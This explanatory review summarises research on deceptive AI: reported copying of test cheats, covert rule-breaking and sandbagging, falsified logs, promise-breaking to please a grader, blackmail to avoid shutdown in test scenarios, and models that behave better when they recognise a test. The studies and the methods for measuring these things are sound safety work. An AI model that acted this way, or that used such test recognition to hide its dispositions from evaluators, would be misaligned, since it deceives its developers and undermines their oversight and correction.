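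Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The faulty tests also could not be passed honestly, and agents might copy less when they can solve the problem themselves.

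Warnings worked best early, before the record marked a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent explained in the team's chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, which the cheat cannot pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

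## Training a model not to deceive: has the disposition changed?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models out of deception in general instead of penalising one kind of cheating. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) describe the attempt in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. Goals are hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model can take a covert action without a long-term plan, so the count is only a rough guide to scheming.

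The researchers wrote a short set of principles for OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini. The main one forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Others told the model to report violations and to raise conflicts instead of settling them in secret. The researchers trained the models with a method called deliberative alignment, which has two stages. The model first imitates examples of reasoning that applies the principles, with their text removed from the prompt so that it has to learn them. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, in which another model scores its behaviour against the principles.

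Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, summarise five of the tests:

- **Survey:** the model answers questions in private to earn upgrades, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look power-seeking.
- **Underperformance:** the model learns that a high score on a quiz will lead its developers to remove the ability and not release it.
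- **Impossible task:** the model has to fix a program that nobody could fix, and may claim to have done so.
- **Logs:** the model records a value above a permitted limit and can falsify it to avoid a penalty.
- **Game:** the model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which deceiving the other player can raise its score.

The models were tested in 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but some serious failures remained. The researchers also applied the training to a model in which they had planted a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour succeeded.

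### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they did. The fall from 13% to 0.4% in tests may therefore not carry over to real use. The training could have lowered the rate by making the models less inclined to deceive or by making them better at spotting a test.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. The measured rate is then

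measured rate = (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the share of tests the model recognises and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the rest. If it recognises 35% of tests and misbehaves in 20% of the others, the measured rate is 13%. The table shows three invented ways in which training could bring that down to 0.4%.

| What training changed | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour when the model sees no test | Measured rate |
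|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition only | 35% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Recognition only | 98% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Both | 80% | 2% | 0.4% |

In real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, it would misbehave 0.6%, 20% or 2% of the time, but the test result is the same in each case. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the model isn't acting strategically. It may have learned good behaviour that depends too much on a situation looking like a test, and nobody could tell this apart from a deliberate performance from the test results alone.

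Schoen and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by editing the models' written reasoning to either identify the situation as a test or not. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. They concluded that they could not rule out that recognizing tests explains part of the improvement, and how much it explains is still unknown.

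A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks look suspicious because the stakes are unusually high. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, the test is still a fair guide to how it would behave there. The test is a less reliable guide when the suspicion comes from features that only tests have, such as a company whose emails are all about one convenient secret.

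### Where the recognition came from

o3 learned to recognise tests of its honesty without being deliberately trained to do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the habit to an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant only to improve o3's abilities. During that stage, the share of these tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also did more of what the researchers call metagaming, which is reasoning about hidden graders, monitors and rewards.

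They then compared a late version from that stage with the o3 that OpenAI released. The changes in this table come from the rest of o3's ordinary training, not from the anti-scheming experiment.

| Test | Metagaming, late version | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late version | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

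Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether o3 became honest for good reasons on the logs test or stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, much as other models learned to hide cheating when training penalised them for mentioning it. On the underperformance test, metagaming and misbehaviour rose together, so a model that thinks about oversight does not always behave better. It can also misjudge what a test rewards.

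Written reasoning is an incomplete record. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activations of six open models for signs that the models recognized tests. They found a direction for this recognition, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, at the best layer, a question from an honesty test scored as more test-like along this direction than an ordinary user's message over 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers to such questions contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested.

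The direction may partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and ordinary messages, and it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. But pushing the activations towards the evaluator side could make models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with recognising tests. Test recognition is already affecting assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess an Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

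Studies disagree on how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which misbehaviour increased after researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test, as one would expect if recognition had been holding the misbehaviour back. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The effect probably varies with the model and the task, so a developer would need to measure it each time.

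### Switching the reasoning off

Kaplan's own experiment tests for a hidden disposition by changing a setting. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He then asked the model about other matters, such as whether it would take extra resources for itself or help with a harmful request.

With reasoning switched on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. A difference appeared at 90%. But the model's internal activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. When Kaplan switched reasoning off without changing the weights, the answers also worsened steadily as that share grew.

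The model was apparently not secretly plotting while giving good answers, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers themselves. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the change, perhaps half as much as real reasoning did. The product behaves well if a company always leaves reasoning on, but companies often shorten or disable it to save money, and a safety test run with reasoning on would not show that the model behaves worse without it.

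This comparison requires access only to the setting, not to the model's internals, but it cannot detect a model that recognises the test and so behaves well in every setting. Kaplan found at least as large a shift on his most test-like questions as on the others, which suggests that recognition did not affect his results much.

### Teaching a model that its grader and its developer disagree

A more direct approach is to change the model's beliefs about what a test rewards. Suppose one model is disposed to do what its developer intends, and another is disposed to score well with the grader, the program that scores its work in training. The two will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. A well-made test does reward this, so it cannot distinguish them.

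Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used a choice of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line expression.

1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and manuals set in a world where the grader prefers one-line expressions and users prefer loops. They wrote a second set with the preferences reversed.
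2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and users liked, never how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply copy an example.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy used one-line expressions. If a copy uses them more when the grader is the one who prefers them, the model is siding with the grader.

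The measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants it, users do not) − *R*(users want it, grader does not)

where *R* is how often the model does the thing in question. For the style choices, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, since a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The conflict between the two parties is essential because, when the researchers told a model only one party's preference, it tended to assume that the others agreed. A model that wrote one-line expressions after hearing that the grader liked them might therefore have been trying to please users. Putting the preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, because a model can take it as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interpreted a stated conflict between grader and user this way and sided with the user.

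Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive points in the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any safety training. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The models had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general.

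The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
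|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand column of rates shows why an ordinary test could mislead. A developer who tested only the copies that thought the grader rewarded honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9%, and might have concluded that o3 was becoming more honest. The other copies show that the late version's honesty depended on its thinking that honesty was rewarded. Both groups saw the same prompt, so a general suspicion of being tested would not by itself explain the gap between them.

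Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour for one-line expressions rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

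The results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The honesty documents also described situations much like the promise test. Training on documents creates a new model, and the researchers did not check broadly for other changes the training might have caused. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have no preference for the grader or may have failed to recall the documents. A more capable model might notice that someone had planted its beliefs.

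Most importantly, the versions of o3 had no safety training, so the 87% is not direct evidence about the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues also did not test the models from the anti-scheming experiment. Applying the method to those models before and after their training would be a good way to find out what the training changed. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the researchers suggested that the method could also reveal other tendencies, such as flattery or secret loyalties, but they had not explored this much.

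### Teaching reasons instead of answers

If examples of good behaviour can teach a model to please whoever grades it, a developer might do better to teach it why the behaviour is good. Anthropic takes this view in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. But it generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules do not anticipate every situation and narrow training can have broad effects.

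Anthropic gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject. If training enforces this rule even when it doesn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first, and act on that elsewhere. Anthropic also expects values "merely imposed on us by others" to be brittle, and values that we understand and endorse to hold up better under pressure. This expectation rests on an analogy with people, so it needs testing on models.

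*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by doing something wrong. In the best-known one, the agent learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it can blackmail him. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour over three such scenarios after different kinds of extra training.

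| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the training differed so much from the test. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, whereas in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. This training also got the same result as a set of examples containing far more text. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%.

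Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in quite different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this fixing the symptom but not the underlying problem. Training on scenarios like the test also makes the test less useful for finding out whether the problem is still there.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more exactly how reasons could affect what a model learns from examples. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses as a preference for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained it as a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing that taste. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art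 and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political opinions. The conversations fitted both values, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

They then trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept its own replacement, followed by ordinary example conversations. In scenarios like the blackmail test, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Imitating examples with written reasoning, the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With much more data, though, the examples alone did as well in Qwen3-32B.

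Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than extra rules. They expanded a set of five rules either by explaining the values behind them or by adding more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. These experiments all come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found a less reliable benefit from such documents.

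### Whether a trained character is also a surface

A model that explains its good behaviour may have learned only to produce explanations. If graders reward admirable reasoning, a model that optimises for their approval will produce it. Jose and Stastny's models defended a new view of reward hacking in debates, but their behaviour did not change accordingly. A model's account of its values is therefore weak evidence that it acts on them.

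Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model trained on documents about the constitution might recite it without acting on it. They found that models which remembered the documents better also did better on open questions about values and blackmailed less, which suggests that the training affected more than memory. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The good behaviour seems to depend partly on whether the model is acting as Claude.

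The best reply is that a changed disposition would produce good conduct in unfamiliar situations. A model that had memorised approved answers should not behave better as an agent after giving advice about other people's dilemmas. The improvement from the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. If a character reliably governs what a model does, including in situations nobody has checked, it is a disposition even though training put it there. Askell and colleagues similarly say that people's characters also come from their nature and experience.

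This is stronger evidence against the claim that the model has memorised its character than against the claim that the character is for show. Anthropic had pre-trained the models before it published the blackmail study, so the scenarios were new to them, but a model might still have recognised that it was being tested. Under the constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a model could learn to agree with that rule without following it. Progress on known scenarios also does not rule out misbehaviour in others. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic found cases in simulated work where frontier models altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

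Askell and colleagues plan for the possibility that the character training fails. They ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight above its other values, and they want this priority to hold even if Claude doesn't accept their reasons, so that people could still correct Claude if its values turned out to be bad. But training has to instil this priority too, and a model that only appeared to have it would pass the same tests as one that had it.
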